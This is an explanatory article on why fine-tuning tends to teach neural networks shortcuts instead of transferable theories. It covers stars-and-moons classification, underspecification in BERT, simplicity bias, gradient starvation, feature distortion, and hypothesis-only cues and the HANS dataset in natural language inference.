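# Why fine-tuning on one task tends to teach neural networks shortcuts rather than transferable theories

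## What fine-tuning is, and how a shortcut differs from a theory

Fine-tuning means training a neural network further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to improve the outputs. A fine-tuned network usually does well on new examples of the task it trained on, but often does badly on a closely related task. The common explanation is that it has learned a shortcut, a cue that happens to work on the training data, rather than the facts that make the answers right. Some researchers still hope that fine-tuning can teach a network something general, such as how objects fall or what causes what.

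### How fine-tuning works

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, the leading models pretrain on tens of trillions of tokens, while later training uses smaller datasets and is narrower in scope. Few developers publish the whole process, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Those models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger model, base training took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, and all the fine-tuning that turned it into a reasoning model took about nine days.

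The base model is the network before it is fine-tuned on the task in question. It may have only been pretrained, or it may also have gone through several rounds of fine-tuning for other purposes, such as conversation.

The two main ways to fine-tune a network are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the training data pair each input x with an answer y for the network to reproduce. Training minimizes the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the network assigns to y given x. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.69, while 0.99 gives about 0.01. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as imitation of an expert. In RL, the network produces its own answers, a reward function r(x, y) scores them, and training raises the average score. RL therefore requires a way to grade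 answers, but nobody has to supply the right ones.

Both objectives depend only on the network's outputs on the training inputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on those inputs therefore get the same score, even if they arrive at their answers for different reasons and would behave differently on other inputs.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of computing resources for a large model. Many experiments instead train an adapter, a small set of added weights, and keep the original weights fixed. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard kind, low-rank adaptation. If a layer's weights form a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx, up to a scaling constant. B starts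 at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. The language model GPT-3 has square weight matrices 12,288 values wide. Each holds about 151 million values, while A and B together hold about 98,000 when r = 4. Across all of GPT-3, LoRA can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000.

When an experiment fine-tunes a model with an adapter such as LoRA, a failure to generalize might come from the adapter rather than from fine-tuning itself. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, reports that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores on the training task don't establish that the two would behave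 alike on a different task.

### Many rules fit the same data

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat any trained network as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and ask which rules pass a series of tests. In their example, a network must classify small pictures as showing either a white star or a white moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

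Most possible rules get the training pictures wrong. For example, "answer *star* whenever there is a white pixel" fails because moons are white too. Some rules get the training pictures right but only memorize them, so they fail an in-distribution test, which uses new pictures drawn in the same way as the training ones. At least three rules pass this test. One uses shape, another counts white pixels (the moons are smaller), and another uses location. All three do equally well, so more in-distribution testing can't tell them apart.

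An out-of-distribution test uses pictures drawn differently, so that the rules give different answers. Counting pixels fails when the sizes are randomized, and the location rule fails when the shapes are moved around. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network on the stars and moons, it easily sorted new pictures of the same kind but fell to random guessing once location no longer predicted the answer, because it had learned location rather than shape. On this account, a shortcut is a rule that passes the in-distribution test but fails the out-of-distribution one, while the intended rule (here, shape) passes both.

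Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer and location as the wrong one. The paper makes the same point, that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer. A network that goes by location fits its training data and fails only at what people wanted it to learn, which the data did not specify. The outcome also depends on the learner. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image. A learner's tendency towards some kinds of rule over others, when the data allow several, is called its inductive bias.

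Shortcuts also occur in serious applications, not just with toy pictures. The same paper describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

A more recent paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input but has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to recognize strings made of some zeros followed by equally many ones. If the training data contain no string with unequal runs, the rule "zeros, then ones" fits all the data and is shorter because it leaves out the counting. The two definitions mostly cover the same rules, but a rule that relies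 on an irrelevant cue and is more complicated than the intended one is a shortcut only under the definition from Geirhos and colleagues. Their definition is also easier to apply, because one can test a large network out of distribution, but measuring the length of the rule it has learned is harder.

A model can pass an out-of-distribution test and still rely on shortcuts, though. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, took question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about short passages. They ranked the models by accuracy on five other question sets, and again by how much they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer that stands near words from the question. With one of the sets, NaturalQuestions, the two rankings barely agreed (a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be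 perfect agreement). Accuracy on SQuAD's own in-distribution test matched the shortcut ranking far better, at 0.70. Part of the reason is that the other sets contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD, so a model that relies on them can score well on both. To detect a shortcut, a test needs questions where the particular cue the model relies on no longer points to the right answer.

### What a theory would be

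Cognitive scientists are interested in an alternative to shortcuts that does more than get one task right. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two views of learning. In the first, learning is pattern recognition, which means finding features that predict a label or a reward. In the second, the learner builds a model of what produces the observations and uses it to explain, imagine alternatives and plan. The models of this kind that people develop early in life are called intuitive theories. Two-month-old infants already expect objects to persist when out of sight, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. By their first birthday, they have some grasp of support, inertia and collisions.

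These theories need no equations. Lake and colleagues favour the proposal that intuitive physics resembles the physics engine of a video game. The mind builds a rough scene with objects, weights and friction, then runs it forward to see what happens. The simulation is approximate and often wrong in detail, but the same simulation can predict whether a tower of blocks will fall, which way it will fall, and what would happen if someone took a block away, glued two together or knocked the table. A learner that depends on visual patterns might need new features or new training for each of those questions.

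Here, a transferable theory means knowledge of what produces the data, which can be used on different tasks that depend on the same facts. Lake and colleagues suggest how to recognize one, using the example of a network that learns to predict how balls bounce in a box. If the network has learned something like Newtonian mechanics, it should also be able to make predictions for more balls, differently shaped objects and tilted boxes, and eventually for towers of blocks, since these obey the same laws.

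A theory is more than an intended rule. A network that sorts stars from moons by shape has the intended rule but no theory. Similarly, a single stack of rigid blocks stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the surface it rests on. A network could apply that rule perfectly to answer "stable" or "unstable", without taking any shortcut, and still be unable to use the rule for anything else. Failure on a related task is therefore evidence against a theory, but only sometimes evidence of a shortcut.

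One fair objection to this standard is that people come to a new task with years of experience, while the game-playing networks that Lake and colleagues discussed started from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, but replied that the ability to use prior knowledge was exactly what they wanted machines to have. The objection is much weaker for fine-tuning, because a base model has already been trained on text that describes falling objects many times. Fine-tuning on a physical task might only have to connect the task to this existing knowledge, rather than build a theory from scratch. When transfer fails, one has to ask both whether the model had the relevant knowledge and whether fine-tuning connected the task to it.

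### Four tests of transfer

*Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of test, roughly in order of increasing difficulty. The models studied were vision language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, and their task was to judge from a picture whether a tower of blocks would fall. The same four kinds of test can be used for almost any task.

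The test on **new examples** uses towers the model hasn't seen, in the sizes it trained on. A model that passes hasn't just memorized its examples, but it could still be using any of the shortcuts. A model that fails has either memorized its examples or not learned the task at all.

**Larger or harder examples.** After training on towers of two to four blocks, the model is tested on towers of five to seven. Success shows that its rule is not tied to the training sizes, though a cue such as how far the top block leans out might also work on taller towers. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because bigger problems may be harder in themselves. People also judge the taller towers less accurately on average.

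One test keeps the task the same but changes its appearance, replacing computer-drawn blocks with photographs of real wooden ones. A model that passes does not depend on the simulator's colours or lighting. A model that fails may have relied on them, or it may have trouble making out the blocks in a photograph.

**A different task that depends on the same facts.** The pictures are still computer-drawn, but the model must now say whether any other blocks would fall if the red one were not there. This requires judging stability, so knowledge of support should help. Passing is the best behavioural evidence for a theory that these tests can offer, as long as no single cue gives away the answers to both the old and new questions. Failing shows that the model did not apply what it had learned to the new question, but not why.

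As a control, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained some models on a mixture of both tasks. Those models did well on both, which rules out lack of capacity as the reason.

Another is the format of the answer. In a follow-up paper, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model to move a block sideways and up onto a tower, which takes two numbers. They then asked it only for the sideways move, which takes one. The model averaged 5.4 out of 20, partly because it often still gave two numbers. Counting only answers in the right format, it averaged 12.8, so roughly half of the shortfall had to do with format. A model trained on the same task with SFT scored 19.3 on the sideways move with all its answers counted.

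A model could also fail because of perception. To judge a tower from a picture, it has to pick out the blocks and estimate distances and volumes before it can reason about gravity. It could have a serviceable notion of support but apply it to a scene it has misread. The 2025 paper suggests giving models the same information in symbolic or schematic form, which would separate perception from physical reasoning.

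Researchers can also look inside a network with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations to see what information they contain. In the 2026 experiments, even before fine-tuning, probes could tell from the base model's activations whether a tower was stable, although the model's own answers were much less accurate. Linguists would call this a gap between competence and performance. But a few pixels along the centre line of these images are enough to give the answer, so the probes may themselves have relied on a shortcut, picking up a pattern in the picture and nothing about physics.

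Brief retraining can reveal more than a model's direct answers. The researchers took an older model that they had fine-tuned to shift the top block, and that had failed to transfer to stability judgments. When they gave it a few steps of SFT on stability, it learned the new task faster than the base model did. The first round of training had helped with the second, even though the model's direct answers had shown no sign of it.

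## Why training on one task favours the shortcut

Rules that agree on the training data get the same loss, so a network can learn a shortcut. But why networks learn shortcuts so often depends on how training changes the weights and, in a fine-tuned network, on what the base model had already learned.

### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on in-distribution tests. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the time D for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A high transmission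 rate with a short infectious period can fit these counts as well as a low rate with a long period, yet the forecasts for the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting started.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in BERT, a language model that researchers commonly fine-tuned at the time. They pretrained it five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models performed about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. But the models differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. For each profession, the researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", then compared the results with the actual share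 of women in that profession in the United States. The correlation between the two was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, and it was only weakly related to a model's accuracy.

This can happen even without differences in pretraining. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of an image classifier from the same base model. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 1.9 points when the researchers altered the images' contrast.

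This problem differs from the one that arises when the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of photographs of skin lesions, where doctors had drawn in ink around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that isn't in the rest of the picture. If so, the most accurate model for those photographs has to use it, and every well-trained copy should have the same fault, whereas the copies in the BERT experiment had different faults.

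But underspecification alone doesn't explain why networks in controlled experiments learn the shortcut nearly every time. If training picked at random among the rules that fit the data, networks would often learn the intended one.

### A worked example

Logistic regression, which is about the simplest model that learns by gradient descent, already shows the effect. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two features. The intended feature is x₁ = y and the shortcut is x₂ = 3y, so either one gives the answer. The model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers with its sign. The loss for an example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), and a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by the average of

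η · p · y · (x₁, x₂), where p = 1/(1 + e^(ys)).

Here p is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer.

Both weights start at zero. In every example, y·x₁ is 1 and y·x₂ is 3, so each step adds three times as much to w₂ as to w₁. The weights are therefore always c and 3c for some number c, and the score is cy + 9cy, with the shortcut supplying nine tenths of it. Accuracy on the training data is 100%. If the shortcut becomes random, the model is right only when x₂ agrees with the label, which is half the time. If the shortcut is reversed, the score becomes cy − 9cy and every answer is wrong.

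More training doesn't help, because the ratio never changes. The steps also get smaller. p falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 once the score reaches 4.6, so each example then changes the weights only a fiftieth as much. At that point w₁ is only 0.46. Without the shortcut, w₁ would have had to reach 4.6 to reduce the loss as much.

The weights (10c, 0) would give exactly the same training scores while ignoring the shortcut, but they are about three times as far from the starting point, and nothing makes gradient descent go that far. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) saw something similar in a real network in *One-Pixel Shortcut*. They changed a single pixel in each training image, with the same position and colour for every image of a class. When the network reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less than those of a network trained on the unaltered images.

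Now suppose the shortcut is reversed in 5% of the training examples. The intended feature is still perfect, and the shortcut is right only 95% of the time. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

w₁ = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.5 × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35.

The model already gets all the ordinary examples right and all the reversed ones wrong. For the ordinary examples, p has dropped to about 0.01. For the reversed ones it is about 0.97, so these few examples now supply most of the gradient. They push w₁ up and w₂ down:

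| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Training accuracy | Accuracy on reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 95% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 95% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.76 | 95% | 0% |
| 23 | 1.87 | 0.61 | 100% | 100% |

The model gets the reversed examples right once w₁ is more than three times w₂, which happens at step 23. If training continues, w₁ grows without limit while w₂ settles near 0.49, so the intended feature eventually dominates. But training accuracy stays at 95% for the first 22 steps, and a model stopped there follows the shortcut whenever the two features disagree. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same change would take roughly ten times as many steps.

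### What makes a feature easy

In this example, training favours the shortcut because its numbers are three times as large. Real networks take in pixels or words, where it is less obvious what makes one feature easier to learn than another.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, define a feature's simplicity by the boundary needed to classify examples with it. A simple feature separates positive from negative examples with one cut, while a complex feature needs several cuts because the two classes alternate in bands. They trained networks on examples with one simple feature and 49 complex ones, each of which was enough to give the right answer. The networks used only the simple one. Scrambling it reduced them to chance accuracy, while scrambling all the complex features had no effect on their answers. The networks could still learn the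 complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the simple one.

The result was the same with images. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Several standard image classifiers learned the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

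Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature unreliable, so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone. They reached training accuracies between 98.4% and 99.9% but stayed at about 95% on new examples, so they must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over, presumably by memorizing them. The second version of the worked example has a similar setup, but its model has only two weights and cannot memorize the exceptions, so enough training leads it to the intended feature.

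Shah and colleagues proved a narrower result than they observed. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature, one complex feature and a lot of noise. After a fixed number of steps, the weights on the simple feature are far larger than those on the complex one, which have hardly moved from their random starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of the bias, again for one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same bias explains the failures of large networks on ordinary data.

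**Gradient starvation** is an explanation for why the slower feature fails to catch up. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Once a network classifies an example correctly using one feature, that example contributes little to the gradient, so its other features get little further training. This is why w₁ stops at 0.46 instead of 4.6 in the worked example. Formally, one feature starves another if strengthening the first makes the trained network respond less to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples. Their proof assumes a very wide network whose internal features barely change during training, which poorly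 describes networks that learn new features.

They also found the effect in ordinary networks. In a simple two-dimensional task, training longer, changing the optimizer and several common forms of regularization failed to remove it, but a penalty on the size of the network's outputs removed it. Starvation isn't always harmful, because ignoring the weaker features can prevent overfitting if the strong one is still reliable in the test data.

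Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built data in which they could set the two independently, then compared each network with the statistically best classifier, which may also use the shortcut to some extent. When the intended feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, networks still relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did if the shortcut was 64 times as large in the input. This excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

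Linear models, on the other hand, were nearly unbiased. This result differs from the worked example because the data differ. Making a feature three times as large doesn't change which linear rule has the lowest loss, because its weight can be a third as large. The features in these experiments were noisy and often disagreed, so there was one best linear rule for training to approach. In the first version of the worked example, the features never disagree, so many rules fit equally well, and the size of the features determines which one training reaches.

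Hermann and colleagues also give a theorem for very wide networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. If a feature has size a and its average value in a class, before scaling, is μ (larger for more reliable features), the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a·μ. By that formula, the network should be more sensitive to a feature that is right 85% of the time than to one that is right 90% of the time once the less reliable feature is about a quarter larger. However, the proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

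Availability also matters in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize types of bird, where the bird indicated the right answer 99% of the time. The classifiers still relied on the background more than its reliability justified. When the researchers made the background smaller or removed its colour, accuracy improved on pictures where bird and background indicated different answers. Classifiers pretrained on a large image collection were sensitive to the same changes.

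More recent work suggests that the outcome also depends on how the network is trained. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a network to sort coloured handwritten digits into those below five and the rest. It learned the colour first, and the digit became dominant only later, much as in the table above. Smaller batches, meaning fewer examples per step, reduced the reliance on colour. In their theory, too, full-batch training favours the shortcut and small batches favour the intended feature, but the theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two features. Shah and colleagues had included batch size in their search for better settings and found none that helped. The two results are compatible if Shah and colleagues' networks never formed a part for the complex features.

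Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* that examples which encourage shortcuts lower the training loss efficiently but push the model's parameters in directions that don't help on a separate validation set, so one can detect these examples during training and give them less weight. The validation set has to follow the intended rule, so somebody must already know how to exclude the shortcut. The tests used a model of about 3.2 million parameters on artificial problems, such as whether a + b is at least 10, with a ≥ 5 as the shortcut. They provide little evidence about models thousands of times larger.

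### What pretraining makes available

Most of these experiments started with random weights. A fine-tuned network starts with features from pretraining, and some of them are much easier to use than others. This could help or hinder learning the intended rule.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to explain why language models of the time often behaved after fine-tuning as if they lacked the detailed grammatical information that probes could find in them. They fine-tuned several models to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and added a shortcut to the training data. For example, a word like "ever" usually needs a negation in the right place elsewhere in the sentence. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is fine, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" isn't. A model that only checks for a negative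 word wrongly accepts the second sentence.

For each of 20 such pairs of features, they compared how easily a classifier could extract the intended feature and the shortcut from the base model. They measured this by description length, which is roughly how much data and effort a classifier needs to detect a feature accurately. They then varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut appeared without the intended feature, from none to half, and recorded how many of these counterexamples the model needed before it stopped using the shortcut.

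The easier the intended feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another language model. When the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, models adopted it even if the two always occurred together in training. So a network can learn the intended rule even when the shortcut fits the training data equally well, provided that pretraining has made the intended rule easier to extract.

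Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown extractability is the cause. Showing this would require changing how extractable a feature is and checking whether the fine-tuned model changes with it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the test from SFT to RL and found the bias its title describes.

More pretraining can make a network less likely to learn the shortcut. Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. They concluded that pretraining can teach a preference for the grammatical rule, but only with abundant data. Today's leading models pretrain on far more text, so many shortcuts that BERT learned may no longer be the easiest option for them, though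 this is an extrapolation. More pretraining also helps only with features that it makes easy to extract. Grammatical rules apply on every page of the training text, but the rule for whether a pictured tower will fall may be much harder to extract.

Even a network that starts from a good base model can learn a shortcut. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, training on images with the altered pixels cut an image classifier's accuracy on normal images from 94.01% to 15.56%, where guessing would give 10%. A classifier first trained on the normal images also came to rely on the pixels when they fine-tuned it on the altered images, even though it already had features that worked on both. The researchers had designed the pixel to be as easy as possible for a network to detect, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that fine-tuning can make a network rely on a shortcut instead of a rule it already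 has.

### How fine-tuning changes what is already there

Fine-tuning can also damage good features even when the data contains no shortcut. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning of image classifiers with linear probing, which trains only a new final layer on top of frozen features. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning had a higher average accuracy than linear probing in-distribution (85% versus 83%) but a lower one out-of-distribution (59% versus 66%).

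A small version of their argument shows why. Suppose the right output is x₁ + x₂, and the base model computes a feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is what the task needs. A new head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In all the fine-tuning examples, x₂ happens to be 0. Training only the head gives v = 1, and the model is right on every input. Training all the weights in very small steps changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1, which happens at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Because x₂ is always 0, b₂ gets no gradient and stays at 1. The model now fits its training data perfectly, but it multiplies x₂ by 0.79 instead of 1.

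Kumar and colleagues proved a general form of this for two-layer linear networks, assuming good pretrained features and test data that differ a lot from the training data. When these conditions failed in their experiments, full fine-tuning could do better than training the head alone. They propose training the head first and everything else afterwards, so that the features change less. On the same ten datasets, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point in distribution and 10 points out of distribution. Large language models usually use their existing output layer rather than a new, randomly initialised head, so this source of distortion should be weaker in them, though the theorem doesn't show how much remains.

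Because training does not change b₂, the fine-tuned model may also keep shortcuts from the base model. *LEVI* (2024) makes this point using a 2023 result by Xue and colleagues. If a base model gives weight to a misleading feature that never appears in the fine-tuning data, the gradient does not change that weight. The fine-tuned model can then have one shortcut from pretraining and another from fine-tuning, and cleaning up the fine-tuning data removes only the second.

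Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities. They used small models whose abilities they knew exactly, in some cases because they had compiled a program into the weights. One model could count how often a letter, such as *a*, occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count *b* instead, on strings that always had q more *b*s than *a*s, where q was fixed. The model could get every training example right by counting the *a*s as before and adding q, but this method gives the wrong answer on strings without that fixed difference.

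Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability the model still has. They could often locate the wrapper in a few weights or neurons, and removing these restored the old behaviour. A few steps of further training could also restore it, even when the model had seemed to lose the ability entirely. They found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

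Whether a wrapper is a shortcut depends on which existing ability it uses. If the model had already been able to count *b*s, a wrapper that selected this ability would have given it the intended rule. Jain and colleagues call an ability strongly relevant if a simple change to it solves the whole task, and weakly relevant if the change works only on the fine-tuning examples. On this account, fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples would be unlikely to build an understanding of physics that the base model lacked.

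It is unclear how far this holds for large models. The experiments used small models and short fine-tuning runs, often with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. The much longer training runs that produce reasoning models may change a model more than adding a wrapper would.

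## Answering from part of the input in sentence pairs and video questions

Researchers planted most of the shortcuts described so far. Ordinary training sets contain shortcuts too, often because of how people wrote the examples. A partial-input test can find some of them by hiding a part of the input that the task depends on and measuring how often a model still gets the answer right. This works well when the input has two separate parts, such as a pair of sentences, or a video and a question about it.

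### Cues in the second sentence

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For two of the best-known datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI and 35.4% on MNLI. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI.

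The workers fell into habits when writing hypotheses. To contradict a premise they often added a negation, so words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. To write something neutral they added a reason or purpose. For example, one premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the neutral hypothesis is that she sells them to provide for her family. Entailed hypotheses tend to be short and general. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example for a premise about two dogs running through a field used the phrase "animals outdoors", and both words are among the five strongest cues for entailment in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts.

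Deleting the examples that the classifier gets right is not an easy fix. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, where it becomes a cue for them. Some cues also overlap with real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label machine-written hypotheses without the premise.

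A fine-tuned model does not necessarily use every cue in the data. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested which cues models use by having a language model edit sentence pairs to remove a cue without changing the correct label. If the fine-tuned model then gave less probability to the label associated with the cue, it had been relying on that cue. Of ten cues in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

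### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts that use both sentences. They suspected that models trained on MNLI follow three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any sentence made from its words. The rule wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
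- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" would then entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".

These rules usually work on MNLI, whose training set has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle those pairs with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule.

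McCoy and colleagues built a dataset called HANS to test for the three rules. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled in each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment.

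BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 84% on MNLI's own test. Its accuracy on HANS was:

| Rule of thumb | Pairs where the rule is right | Pairs where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" to nearly every pair in HANS. If the artificial sentences had merely confused it, it would have made errors on both entailed and non-entailed pairs. Crowd workers, who also found HANS harder than MNLI, scored 75% on the entailed pairs and 77% on the others.

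BERT did worst on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", and got none of them right. Yet earlier work had found that BERT does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require it to tell a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the model probably had the grammatical information, but that it had not learned from MNLI how that information bears on inference.

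Adding 30,000 new HANS-like pairs (about 8% of the size of MNLI) to the training data raised BERT's accuracy to 100% in all six categories. This shows that the network can represent the right answers, but it could have memorized the templates. Repeating the training with some templates left out, to check for this, gave mixed results. On one kind of pair with a relative clause ("The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" does not entail "The senator saw the actor"), accuracy rose from 1% to 93% even though the model had trained on no pairs of that kind.

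Some passive pairs in HANS are entailed and others are not, depending on who did what. When the training data included only the non-entailed pairs, BERT got every entailed pair wrong, although it had got them all right before the extra training. When the data included only the entailed pairs, it got every non-entailed pair wrong. BERT had apparently replaced the overlap rule with another shortcut, that all passive premises have the same label.

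The extra pairs also helped on an outside dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Where the overlap rule fails, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. Counterexamples can therefore weaken a shortcut even in cases they don't cover, but it is hard to predict how far this effect extends.

### Larger models

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) repeated the experiment ten times, and fine-tuned BERT still averaged 52% on HANS as a whole, where guessing gives 50%. Earlier work had reached 65% by adding training examples with altered syntax. Ravuru and Srivastava rebalanced the training data with respect to the cues they had found and adjusted the model on it, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 percentage points.

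Larger language models do better without any fine-tuning on MNLI. Min and colleagues report 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4o, both prompted with just the question. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested base models from the Llama and Mistral families on HANS and four similar datasets. Accuracy was generally poor with no examples in the prompt but improved a lot with even one, and larger models did better. The researchers found almost no HANS items in the pretraining data they could check, so memorization is an unlikely explanation.

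These numbers don't isolate the effect of scale, because the models also didn't get the narrow training that taught BERT the shortcut. A model can also raise its HANS score just by answering "non-entailment" more often. That was the main reason GPT-4o's score rose to 87% when Min and colleagues gave it a diagram-like representation of each sentence's meaning along with the text. The same addition cut its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%.

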